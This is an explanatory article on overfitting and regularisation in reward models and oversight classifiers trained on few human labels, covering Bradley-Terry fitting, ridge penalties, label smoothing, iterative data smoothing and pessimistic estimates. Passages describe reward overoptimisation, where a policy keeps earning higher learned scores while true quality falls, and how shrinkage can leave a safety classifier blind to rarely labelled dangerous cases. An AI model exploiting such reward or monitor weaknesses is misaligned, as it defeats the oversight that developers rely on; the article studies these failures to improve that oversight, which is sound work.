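# Regularisation and overfitting in reward models and oversight classifiers trained on few human labels

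## What reward models and oversight classifiers learn from human labels

A reward model is a model fitted to human judgements that scores AI outputs. Developers use the scores to train an AI system or to choose among its outputs. An oversight classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples that flags AI inputs, outputs or internal states for a stated concern, such as a request for help with building a weapon or a misleading answer. Both stand in for human reviewers, because no company can pay people to read every output that a language model produces during training. Developers instead buy a limited number of human judgements, fit a model to them and apply the model everywhere else. The fitted model often has far more adjustable parameters than there are judgements, and this mismatch causes much of what goes wrong when labels are few.

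Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the original ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) divides the method into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. The usual reward model is a language model with a small "linear head" added at the end, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers the network has produced by the last word. Reward models are useful because they can score any output after training on a comparatively small amount of human feedback, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out, but relying on so little feedback is also a weakness.

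Some oversight classifiers are language models that screen prompts and responses. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives two of these, WildGuard and Llama Guard, as examples of safety filters for chat applications. Probes are smaller classifiers, usually linear, trained on a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input.

### What a label is, and what it costs

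The most common human label for a reward model is a comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The person may answer on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie, then reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for training. People can also rate a single answer from 1 to 5, or give it a yes or no, as with the thumbs-up button in a chat window. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also includes corrections and free-text comments. The standard label for an oversight classifier is a yes or no on whether a message shows a given concern.

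Human labels are expensive. Lambert's *Preference Data* estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars for some six weeks of deliveries, and that part of the early batches will probably be thrown away. Expert labels cost even more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, paid its annotators 250 dollars an hour. Labels also become less useful as models change, because comparisons work best on outputs from the current family of models. For oversight classifiers, the behaviour of concern may be so rare that there are few real examples to label, whatever the annotation budget.

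Human labels also often disagree with one another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analysed a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts each judged the same 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, which should be the easy ones. The two groups still picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them.

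Some of this disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which is real differences in what people value. Better instructions remove some of the noise. After *Multimodal RewardBench* rewrote its instructions, the share of yes/no correctness judgements on which all three experts agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The experts still disagreed on a quarter of the judgements, even though correctness sounds like a factual question.

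### From labels to a loss

To fit a reward model to comparisons, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a reward r and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing until one knows what the alternatives scored.

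Fitting then means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. In practice the training program minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the cross-entropy loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 when the model gives both answers the same reward. It is 0.13 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap (the preferred answer's reward minus the other's) is −(1 − σ(gap)), so badly wrong predictions produce the largest corrections. The slope never reaches zero, however wide the gap, so a single comparison can push a reward up without limit.

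Oversight classifiers use the same loss on single examples. In logistic regression, the model computes a score s = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input features x plus a constant, and treats p = σ(s) as the probability that the label is yes. With y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no, the loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a yes label, this loss reduces to −log σ(s), which is the comparison loss with the score in place of the gap. When the reward is linear, r = w·x, the gap between two answers is w·(x(A) − x(B)), so a comparison is exactly a yes/no example whose input is the difference between the two answers' feature lists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Most of what statisticians know about fitting logistic regressions to small samples therefore applies to reward models, at least to their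 linear heads.

Bradley-Terry is a convenient but fairly crude assumption. It gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups of people with opposite tastes. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on labels from both Jha's experts and crowdworkers fits a compromise weighted by how many labels each group supplied.

### Overfitting, bias and variance

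Low loss on the labels used for fitting is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases, so practitioners divide their labels into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate the error on new cases. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn against confusing test error with the true average error over all possible cases. With thirty test labels, the two can differ widely.

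Overfitting means fitting accidental features of the training labels, which raises error on new cases from the same source. Bandeira and colleagues set their students an exercise with five points from the curve y = x², each with a little random noise. A straight line can't follow the curve, however many points there are. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable coefficients, so it passes exactly through all five points, noise included. Its training error is zero, but it may be far from the true curve between the points.

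For squared error, this trade has an exact form. Suppose that the true value at some input is f(x), that a label equals f(x) plus random noise, and that one averages over all the training sets one might have drawn. Then

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Imagine a hundred teams, each of which hires its own annotators, collects 200 labels, fits the same type of model and scores the same new answer. The distance between the average of their hundred scores and the true value is the bias: error that remains on average over possible training sets. The scatter of the scores around their own average is the variance: error that comes from the particular labels drawn. The noise is the scatter in a fresh human label, which no model can predict. The straight line in the exercise suffers from bias, the fourth-degree polynomial from variance. (Cross-entropy loss does not split so neatly,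 though the same tension exists there.)

Collecting more labels reduces variance but not bias. The formula assumes a single true f(x). If crowdworkers and experts hold different views, a model trained on crowdworkers' labels will differ from the experts' view by an amount that more of those labels won't reduce. Jha conjectures, but has not tested, that reward-model training inherits the disagreement measured on individual comparisons.

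Overoptimisation, which is easily confused with overfitting, means pursuing a learned reward so far that true quality falls while the learned reward still rises. Lambert distinguishes the two by which quantities diverge. In overfitting, training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy on the same task gets worse. In overoptimisation, the language model gets better at earning the reward model's score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer reflects what users want. A typical result is long, confident answers that don't help users.

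These failures can contribute to one another. An overfitted reward model gives more accidental high scores for a training process to find, and Lambert lists reward model overfitting among possible sources of overoptimisation. Even without overfitting, a reward model can mislead if its labels captured the wrong thing. The use of these terms also varies. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) applies "over-optimization" to reward models whose predicted preference probabilities approach 1, which is closer to overfitting under the definitions here.

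### The ridge penalty

Regularisation is any restriction on fitting that accepts some bias to reduce variance. Statisticians call it shrinkage when the restriction pulls estimates towards a fixed point, such as zero or a population average. Charles Stein's proof that a deliberately biased estimate could beat the obvious unbiased one was startling at the time. As Bandeira and colleagues recount, when three or more quantities are estimated together, some shrinkage estimator has lower expected squared error than least squares, whatever the true values are.

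The workhorse is the ridge penalty, also called L2 regularisation, which adds a cost proportional to the sum of squared weights. For a linear model with n labels, in the convention of Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, one chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n) × Σ (y − w·x)² + λ × Σ w²,

where the first sum runs over the labels, the second over the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In matrix form, with the inputs stacked in a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the answer is w = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n, where I is the identity matrix.

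The formula becomes much easier to read one direction at a time. A "direction" here is a particular combination of features, and any dataset has a set of perpendicular directions, its principal components, along which the inputs vary independently of each other in the sample. Let z be an input's position along one of them (centred so that its average is zero), let d be the variance of z, and let c be the average of z times y. Without a penalty, the best weight is c/d: this is the least-squares estimate. With the penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives dw + λw = c, so that

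w = c / (d + λ) = (c/d) × d/(d + λ).

In each direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate by d/(d + λ), where d measures how much the training data vary in that direction. The factor is close to 1 when d is much larger than λ, and falls towards 0 when the examples hardly differ. Bandeira and colleagues derive the same factor without dividing the squared error by the number of examples, n, so their λ must be n times as large to have the same effect. Penalty values copied between papers may therefore need rescaling.

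Shrinking the poorly covered directions most makes sense because least squares is least reliable there. The variance of its estimate along a direction is the noise variance divided by n × d. The table shows a case with 20 labels, noise variance 1, a true weight of 1 in every direction and λ = 0.1.

| Variance of the data along the direction (d) | Share of the least-squares estimate that ridge keeps | Expected squared error of the weight, least squares | Expected squared error of the weight, ridge |
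|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 5.00 | 0.87 |

The ridge penalty makes almost no difference in the well-covered direction, but it cuts the error in the worst one by more than four fifths. Even so, the remaining error is little better than the 1.00 that would result from setting that weight to zero without collecting any labels. Ridge has prevented a wildly wrong estimate but recovered almost nothing about the direction.

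If the labelled examples barely differ in the feature that marks dangerous cases, ridge regularisation will keep an oversight classifier's weight on that feature near zero. The classifier will be stable, but it will miss the dangerous cases. Only labelled examples that differ more in that feature can fix this.

Ridge also gives the most probable weights if we assume beforehand that each weight was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In Liu and Dobriban's convention, the matching λ is the noise variance divided by the product of n and the bell curve's variance, though neither variance is known in practice. The penalty should therefore be stronger when labels are noisier and weaker when there are more of them.

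The usual substitute is cross-validation, which splits the labels into five or ten parts, fits the model on all parts but one, and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then picks the λ with the lowest average error. Liu and Dobriban found that, under their assumptions, this procedure picks a slightly too strong penalty because each fit uses fewer labels than the final one will. With five parts, they correct for this by multiplying λ by 0.8. The correction barely changed the test error on the two real datasets they tried.

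Cross-entropy loss has no such closed formula, but the same description holds approximately, with each example's contribution to d weighted by p(1 − p). That weight is at most a quarter and falls towards zero as the model's prediction nears certainty. Ridge also pulls the weights of correlated features towards each other (*Ridge Regularization*, 2020), which matters when several features measure nearly the same thing.

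Several other regularisers are common:

- An L1 penalty, or lasso, charges for the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. It sets many weights exactly to zero, which suits problems where only a few features matter.
- Early stopping halts the step-by-step fitting before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually once validation error stops improving. Lambert reports that reward-model developers most often make a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.
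- Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that predictions cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.
- Label smoothing replaces a hard label of 1 with something a little lower, and the zeros with something a little higher. *RRPO* (2025), a paper on emotional speech synthesis, uses it as one of three regularisers when fine-tuning a reward model on a small human-annotated set.

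### More features than labels

Even when labels outnumber features, chance can leave a sample with almost no information about some directions in feature space. Suppose the features are independent and have equal variance, so that no direction varies more than another in the population. With four random examples per feature, the sample variance is still about nine times as large in the best-covered direction as in the worst, according to an approximation that Bandeira and colleagues give for normally distributed features. With 100 examples and 81 features, the ratio is about 360.

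When there are more features than labels, the training data have no variance in some directions, and least squares has no single solution. With one training example that has features (2, 1) and label 2, the weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly. For a new case with features (0, 1), they predict 0, 0.4 and 2 respectively.

The data cannot determine which weights are right, so the training method determines which ones the model learns. A vanishingly small L1 penalty selects (1, 0). A vanishingly small ridge penalty selects (0.8, 0.4), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights; *Double Descent* (2024) gives the general result. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, also reaches (0.8, 0.4) without an explicit penalty, so it regularises the model even when the person training it did not intend to.

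In real use, parameters outnumber labels by far more. A linear head that reads 4,096 internal values and trains on 200 yes/no labels can fit any pattern of 200 answers, even one generated by coin flips, unless some inputs are duplicates or otherwise degenerate. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the head has learned anything real. Whether it works on new cases depends on how well the fitting method's bias toward small weights, or toward few nonzero weights, suits the problem.

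### Scoring a classifier

Held-out accuracy can mislead when one class is rare, because a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of cases are bad. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three positives and four negatives form twelve positive-negative pairs, so a classifier that orders ten of them correctly has an AUC of 10/12, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. For reward models, the equivalent is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the human's choice the higher score.

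AUC does not measure performance at the particular threshold used to make decisions. A classifier with a very high AUC can catch 90% of bad cases and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If one case in a thousand is bad, about eleven of every twelve flags will be false alarms.

The nine cases below begin with a choice among three options and include probes trained on one to ten positive examples. They test how far shrinkage can make up for missing labels, what happens when favouring small weights is a mistake, and whether anyone can detect that mistake from so few labels.

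## A single comparison can produce an unbounded reward

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the smallest of the nine cases, with only three options to score, to explain why reward models overfit. Options 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1), or 0.73.

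The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate. Option 1 should win about 731 of them, which makes the fitted difference in reward log(731/269), or 1.00. Chance variation in the count typically moves this estimate by about 0.07.

Suppose option 1 wins the lone comparison with option 3, and let r be the difference r(1) − r(3). The loss, log(1 + exp(−r)), is 0.31 at the true value r = 1 and 0.007 at r = 5, and it keeps falling as r grows. No other comparison involves option 3, so the best fit is r = +∞. If option 3 wins instead, the best fit is r = −∞. The first outcome has probability 0.73 and the second 0.27, and neither recovers the true value of 1.

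In practice, training stops while the reward difference is still finite, so its size depends mostly on how long training ran. Gradient descent with steps of size 1 on this comparison alone takes the difference past 5 after about 150 steps and past 10 after about 22,000.

In the unlucky 27% of cases, one noisy label makes the reward model overfit, and a system that picks the option with the highest learned reward will then pick option 3 and lose the full reward of 1.

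Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem (their Theorem 2.2). For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between the rare pair. The pair then comes up exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and option 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, which multiply to just over 0.09. This bound is conservative for the loss, because a single win for option 1 also makes the expected loss infinite. The proof needs option 3 to win only for the worse outcome, choosing the wrong option.

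This is consistent with the standard result that fitted rewards converge to the true ones as data accumulate, because that result assumes the mix of comparisons stays fixed. In the theorem, the rare pair gets rarer as the dataset grows, so a bigger dataset still contains about one example of it. Many preference datasets likewise contain each answer in just one comparison. Language-model reward models avoid option 3's unbounded reward only because the same weights score every answer, so evidence about one answer also constrains the scores of others.

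### What a ridge penalty buys

Adding a ridge penalty to the lone comparison gives it a finite answer. If option 1 wins, one minimises

log(1 + exp(−r)) + (k/2) × r²,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives k × r = 1/(1 + exp(r)), which is easy to solve numerically. If option 3 wins, the answer is the same number with a minus sign. The table measures the results against the true difference of 1. (This arithmetic is an added illustration and does not appear in Zhu and colleagues' paper.)

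| Penalty k | Estimate if option 1 wins | Estimate if option 3 wins | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | −3.36 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 8.87 | 9.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | −1.63 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Comparison ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the row for k = 1, the average estimate is 0.73 × 0.40 − 0.27 × 0.40, or 0.19, which differs from the true value by 0.81. Squaring that difference gives the 0.66. The estimates scatter very little around their average, so the variance is only 0.13.

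Nearly all the improvement down the table comes from lower variance, as expected. At k = 0.01 the average estimate is too high, and strengthening the penalty to 0.1 reduces the bias as well as the variance. Unpenalised logistic fits to small samples tend to overshoot, so a little shrinkage corrects some of the bias. Beyond that point, more shrinkage lowers the variance but increases the bias.

The best possible penalty here is about 0.84, which gives an error of 0.79, hardly different from the error at k = 1. Ignoring the comparison would give an error of 1.00, so even with the best penalty, one comparison removes only about a fifth of the error. Finding that penalty also required knowing the true difference in advance.

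A penalty on the difference also leaves the decision unchanged. When option 3 wins its comparison, the model still ranks it above option 1, by 0.40 instead of infinity, and a system that takes the top-scoring option makes the same mistake 27% of the time. Penalising each of the three rewards separately works better. The thousand comparisons keep options 1 and 2 about one unit apart, while the penalty pulls option 3 towards the average of all three. Once k exceeds roughly 1.5 (with the losses summed over comparisons), option 1 stays on top whichever way the single comparison goes. A penalty can therefore correct the ranking if it pulls the poorly measured option towards a sensible value.

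### Divergence in trained reward models

The problem persists in large networks despite their shared weights. If a reward model ranks every training comparison correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss on each one, so no finite rewards minimise the unpenalised loss, however many comparisons there are. A network with billions of parameters can often rank them all correctly.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for graded comparisons in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns a reward for each answer, along with thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into seven intervals, one for each level. If every training gap falls inside the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, and the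 loss approaches zero as that number grows.

Their remedy is an L2 penalty on the thresholds alone. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, when the penalty strength λ was 0, rewards kept drifting apart throughout training. At λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 they settled, with preferred answers in the evaluation data scoring roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones roughly −1 to −2. An ordinary ridge penalty on the network's weights brought no improvement in their tests.

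Penalising only the thresholds does not prevent every unbounded reward. The top interval has no upper limit, so a comparison with the strongest label, taken alone, still has no finite best reward gap. If an annotator called option 3 "significantly better" than option 1 in the three-option problem, this penalty would not stop the divergence. The trained models' rewards stayed bounded anyway, presumably because strongly and weakly labelled answers share the same weights.

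Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how large the reward gap was when each model scored the worse answer higher. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, a standard Bradley-Terry model made 433 such errors, with an average gap of 3.827. The graded model made 282, with an average gap of 0.501. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.827 amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Training a system on such a score would strongly reinforce those errors. The difference between the models can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the graded model also learned from richer labels, and compressing every reward shrinks the correct gaps along with the mistaken ones.

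A recent paper, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, addresses the same drift by adding a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It proves that this penalty rules out solutions in which predicted preferences reach certainty, so the best fit is always finite.

### Softening the labels

One can also change the target the model fits instead of constraining its weights. If fixed label smoothing lowers the winner's label from 1 to 0.95, the loss on the single comparison is smallest where σ(r) = 0.95, at r = 2.94. This reward is finite but still large for one label. If the true difference is 1, the expected squared error is about 6.95, nearly all of it variance.

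Fixed smoothing also biases estimates where data are plentiful. Option 1 wins 73.1% of its thousand comparisons with option 2, but the smoothed labels average 0.708, so the fitted difference is 0.89 instead of 1.00, and collecting more comparisons will not close that gap. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) makes the underlying point that smoothing reduces the prediction-error part of the training update uniformly across all pairs. Ridge, by contrast, barely changes a difference estimated from a thousand comparisons.

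Smoothing can still help in practice. *GRAM* (2025) trains language models to judge pairs of answers directly, and shows that its variant of smoothing can be written as a Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularisation term. The variant raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% in one evaluation and from 82.1% to 83.6% in another. Ordinary smoothing gave 69.1% and 82.5%.

Ideally, a label would be softer when the comparison was closer, and annotators can report how close it was. Afsharrad and colleagues tested a baseline that sets the winner's target to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65 according to how strongly the annotator preferred it. Their learned thresholds gave higher average RewardBench accuracy than these hand-picked targets in five of six combinations of model and dataset. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks language models instead of training rewards, treats constant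 smoothing as a special case of targets that vary with the difference between two scores. It also points out that choosing the best constant after the fact requires human labels that nobody has when a new model arrives.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to simulate how far annotators would agree on each training pair. They asked a Llama model for ten judgements per pair and computed a margin m, equal to 1 if the ten agreed and 0 if they split evenly. The loss became −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the two rewards further apart where the simulated annotators agree. Three people then estimated how ten users would divide on each of 150 test pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on questions with several good answers, but barely changed on questions with a single correct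 answer.

These are small differences on a small test, and the correlation fell on two of the six source datasets. Padmakumar and colleagues call the margin regularisation, but the loss still keeps falling as the gap widens, so the margin does not keep rewards finite. They also warn that aggregating simulated votes can misrepresent groups of users and hide minority views.

### Iterative data smoothing

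Zhu and colleagues' own remedy derives the soft labels from the reward model during training. Each comparison of an answer A with an answer B starts with a hard label y, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Update the rewards by gradient descent on the current labels, with step size α.
2. Move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction: new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

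Suppose β is 0.7, A won, and after one pass through the data the model gives A a 0.55 chance of winning. The label drops from 1 to 0.69. If the prediction after the next pass is 0.58, the label drops again, to 0.61. By then the comparison has little effect on the rewards. If many similar comparisons had already raised the prediction to 0.90, the first update would have lowered the label only to 0.93.

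The method works because rewards and labels change at different speeds. In the three-option setting, the reward difference for a pair moves at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the comparisons, while all labels move at rate β. For a common pair, the rewards match the observed win rate before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the labels reach 0.5 first, so the rewards stay near their equal starting values. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the reward step is about ten times the label step for a pair that makes up 59 of 60 comparisons, but a sixth of the label step for a pair that appears once.

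Training has to stop at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process has a single resting point, where all rewards are equal and all labels are 0.5, so if it ran long enough it would erase even a difference supported by a thousand comparisons. Their guarantee covers the period when common pairs have converged but the labels have hardly moved. They also devised a version that weights each comparison by the model's confidence. Given unlimited data, its resting points include the true rewards, but in preliminary tests it did worse and overfitted.

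The first test of the original method used simulated choices among 10 and 20 options, with 60 comparisons. The expected loss of the ordinary fit started to rise during training, while the loss under data smoothing fell until it levelled off. A simulated system then pursued each learned reward more and more strongly. It ended at the best option with data smoothing, but its true reward eventually declined with the ordinary fit. These results come from one random draw of the data, in a setting designed to make the ordinary fit fail.

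The neural-network test is more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues took prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and replaced the human labels with simulated ones from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so they would know the "true" reward. They fitted reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary fitting began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while data smoothing kept improving until it converged. They then trained a small language model against each method's reward, using the version of the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so ordinary fitting also had the benefit of early stopping. The true reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps under ordinary fitting, but it kept rising under data smoothing. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods differed little in accuracy but still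 produced clearly different language models.

Three things limit what this implies for people with few labels. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, which human annotators don't. Zhu and colleagues decided which version to keep using a large validation set, which a project with few labels lacks. They also set β to 0.7, which leaves only 9% of the original label's weight after two passes, but their theorem assumes that labels barely change, so it can't explain the success.

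The same analysis gives one reason why stopping after a single pass worked for earlier developers. One gradient step from equal rewards ranks options by wins minus losses, and an option with only one comparison can score at most one on that measure.

### Discounting what the data barely cover

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, starts with uncertainty instead of labels. It assumes a linear reward r = w·x, where x lists an answer's features. The possible error in the fitted weights w is larger in some directions than in others.

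Let Σ be the covariance of the comparisons: for each one, take the difference between the two answers' features, multiply it by its own transpose, and average. If e is the error in the fitted weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

eᵀ(Σ + λI)e ≤ C² × [(m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here m is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the size of the weights and C a constant. The quantity γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take when the rewards stay within their assumed limits. Widening those limits shrinks γ exponentially, which weakens the guarantee.

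The left-hand side multiplies the squared error along each principal direction by d + λ, where d is how much the comparisons vary in that direction. If the right-hand side is 0.04 and λ is negligible, the weight can be off by 0.2 in a direction where d = 1, and by 2 where d = 0.01. A reward model can therefore satisfy the bound and predict new comparisons from the same source quite well, but still be badly wrong about anything unusual.

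This matters when someone uses the reward to choose a policy, the rule by which a system selects its outputs. A search for the highest score will favour answers whose scores are too high by accident, and the largest overestimates occur in poorly covered directions. The pessimistic estimate therefore subtracts the largest plausible error from each score. Suppose one answer lies one unit along the well-covered direction, with an estimated reward of 1.0, and another lies one unit along the poorly covered direction, with an estimate of 1.5. Their pessimistic scores are 0.8 and −0.5, so the first answer is chosen even though the second has the higher estimated reward.

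The discount has to apply to differences between answers. If every answer has the same value on some feature, comparisons can't be used to estimate its weight, and a discount based on the raw features would be enormous even though the feature can't affect the choice. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference answer's features from those of every answer. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the reference.

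They also construct a problem with four options in which the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward regardless of the number of comparisons, n. The pessimistic estimate's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the fitted weights improved steadily on the covariance-weighted measure, but the plain estimate's choices did not.

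Pessimism fails if rewards have no limit. In the 2024 simulations with 60 comparisons, it overfitted, as did the ordinary fit. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the unbounded rewards, which makes sense because subtracting a finite allowance from an infinite score leaves it infinite. The formula also assumes fixed features, whereas fine-tuning changes them. For neural networks, developers use rougher substitutes, such as disagreement among several separately trained models (an ensemble) or a penalty on moving far from the original language model.

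### When shrinkage does harm

Like ridge, data smoothing keeps poorly covered differences near zero, even when they matter most. For example, a reward might depend on two features, friendliness and dangerous instructions. Friendliness has a true weight of 1 and is covered by a thousand comparisons. Dangerous instructions have a true weight of −5, but only one comparison isolates them. With k = 1, the model learns a weight of about 1 for friendliness and −0.40 for dangerous instructions. It therefore scores a friendly, dangerous answer 0.60 above a curt, safe one, although the dangerous answer's true reward is 4 lower.

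With a true difference this large, the single comparison goes the right way 99% of the time, so a weak penalty works better. The expected squared error in the danger weight is 21.2 at k = 1 and 3.1 at k = 0.01. When the true difference was 1, the stronger penalty gave a much smaller error. Developers can't work out which case they are in from one comparison. They have to bring in that knowledge from elsewhere, for instance by shrinking the danger weight towards a large negative number instead of zero.

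Pessimism would handle the dangerous answer better if the reference answer is safe, because it penalises unfamiliar outputs for their uncertainty. But it also underrates unfamiliar outputs that are good. Suppose option 3 in the original problem had a true reward of 3, making it the best by a wide margin. It would win its one comparison 88% of the time. Yet a ridge penalty of k = 3 on the three rewards would still rank it below option 1, as would a sufficiently cautious pessimistic estimate. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is weaker when the data cover the best policy poorly.

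The same mathematics shows which comparisons to label next. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about the pair of answers whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. In the original problem, eight more comparisons between options 1 and 2 would change almost nothing. Eight more between options 1 and 3 would cut the chance that option 3 wins the majority from 27% to 6.5%. The chance of an infinite estimate, which requires all nine results to agree, would fall from 100% to 6%.

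## How early reward models were kept from overfitting

Developers were fitting reward models to small sets of human comparisons years before ChatGPT, and controlled overfitting mostly with practical rules. Many of these rules come from a 2017 project on simulated robots and video games and from OpenAI's work on language models between 2020 and 2022. Some are still standard.

### Robots and Atari games

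*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned a reward for each moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of these rewards over each clip. The agents trained on the latest version of this reward model while contractors judged clips of their recent behaviour.

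Each of the eight robot tasks used 700 human comparisons, and each of the seven Atari games used 5,500. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari results were more mixed. The players improved on most games, but none trained on human labels got past the first level of Qbert. Members of the team also taught a robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward formula, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

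These are small numbers even for a small network. The robots' reward model had two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone.

One safeguard was to train three reward models per task, put their outputs on a common scale and average them. Given n labels, each model's training set came from drawing n comparisons at random with replacement, so some comparisons came up several times and others not at all. A draw like this misses about 1/e of the comparisons, or 37%. Christiano and colleagues used 1/e of the data as each model's validation set, presumably the part that its draw had missed. With 700 labels, each model would then train on about 440 different comparisons and keep about 260 for validation. Only about 5% of the labels would miss all three training sets, so the team could validate every model without wasting much data. Averaging also reduces variance. (Researchers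 later used ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation, which a later section covers.)

The team also allowed for careless answers by assuming that an annotator picks at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to B becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)), which never goes below 5% or above 95%. This limits the effect of a mislabelled comparison. Suppose the other labels have led the model to score clip A 5 units above clip B, but one annotator chose B. The slope of the loss for that label, with respect to the score difference, is 0.11 instead of the 0.99 it would be without the adjustment.

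If A wins 73.1% of a thousand comparisons, the adjustment raises the fitted difference from 1.00 to 1.13 because it counts some of A's losses as careless errors, so it isn't a form of shrinkage. A single comparison still has no finite best fit.

### Tuning the penalty by a ratio

Christiano and colleagues used a ridge penalty to limit the size of the weights, and adjusted its strength during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio close to 1 means the model does about as well on new comparisons as on those it was trained on, so it could probably fit the training data more closely without overfitting. A high ratio means that much of what it learned from the training comparisons doesn't apply to new ones.

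This rule suited their setting because labels kept arriving, and the best penalty gets weaker as labels accumulate. Cross-validation would have meant refitting the model many times for every new batch, whereas the ratio uses only two numbers that the training program already computes.

Its weakness is that it controls the gap between the two losses but not their level. The losses in this table are invented to show the difference.

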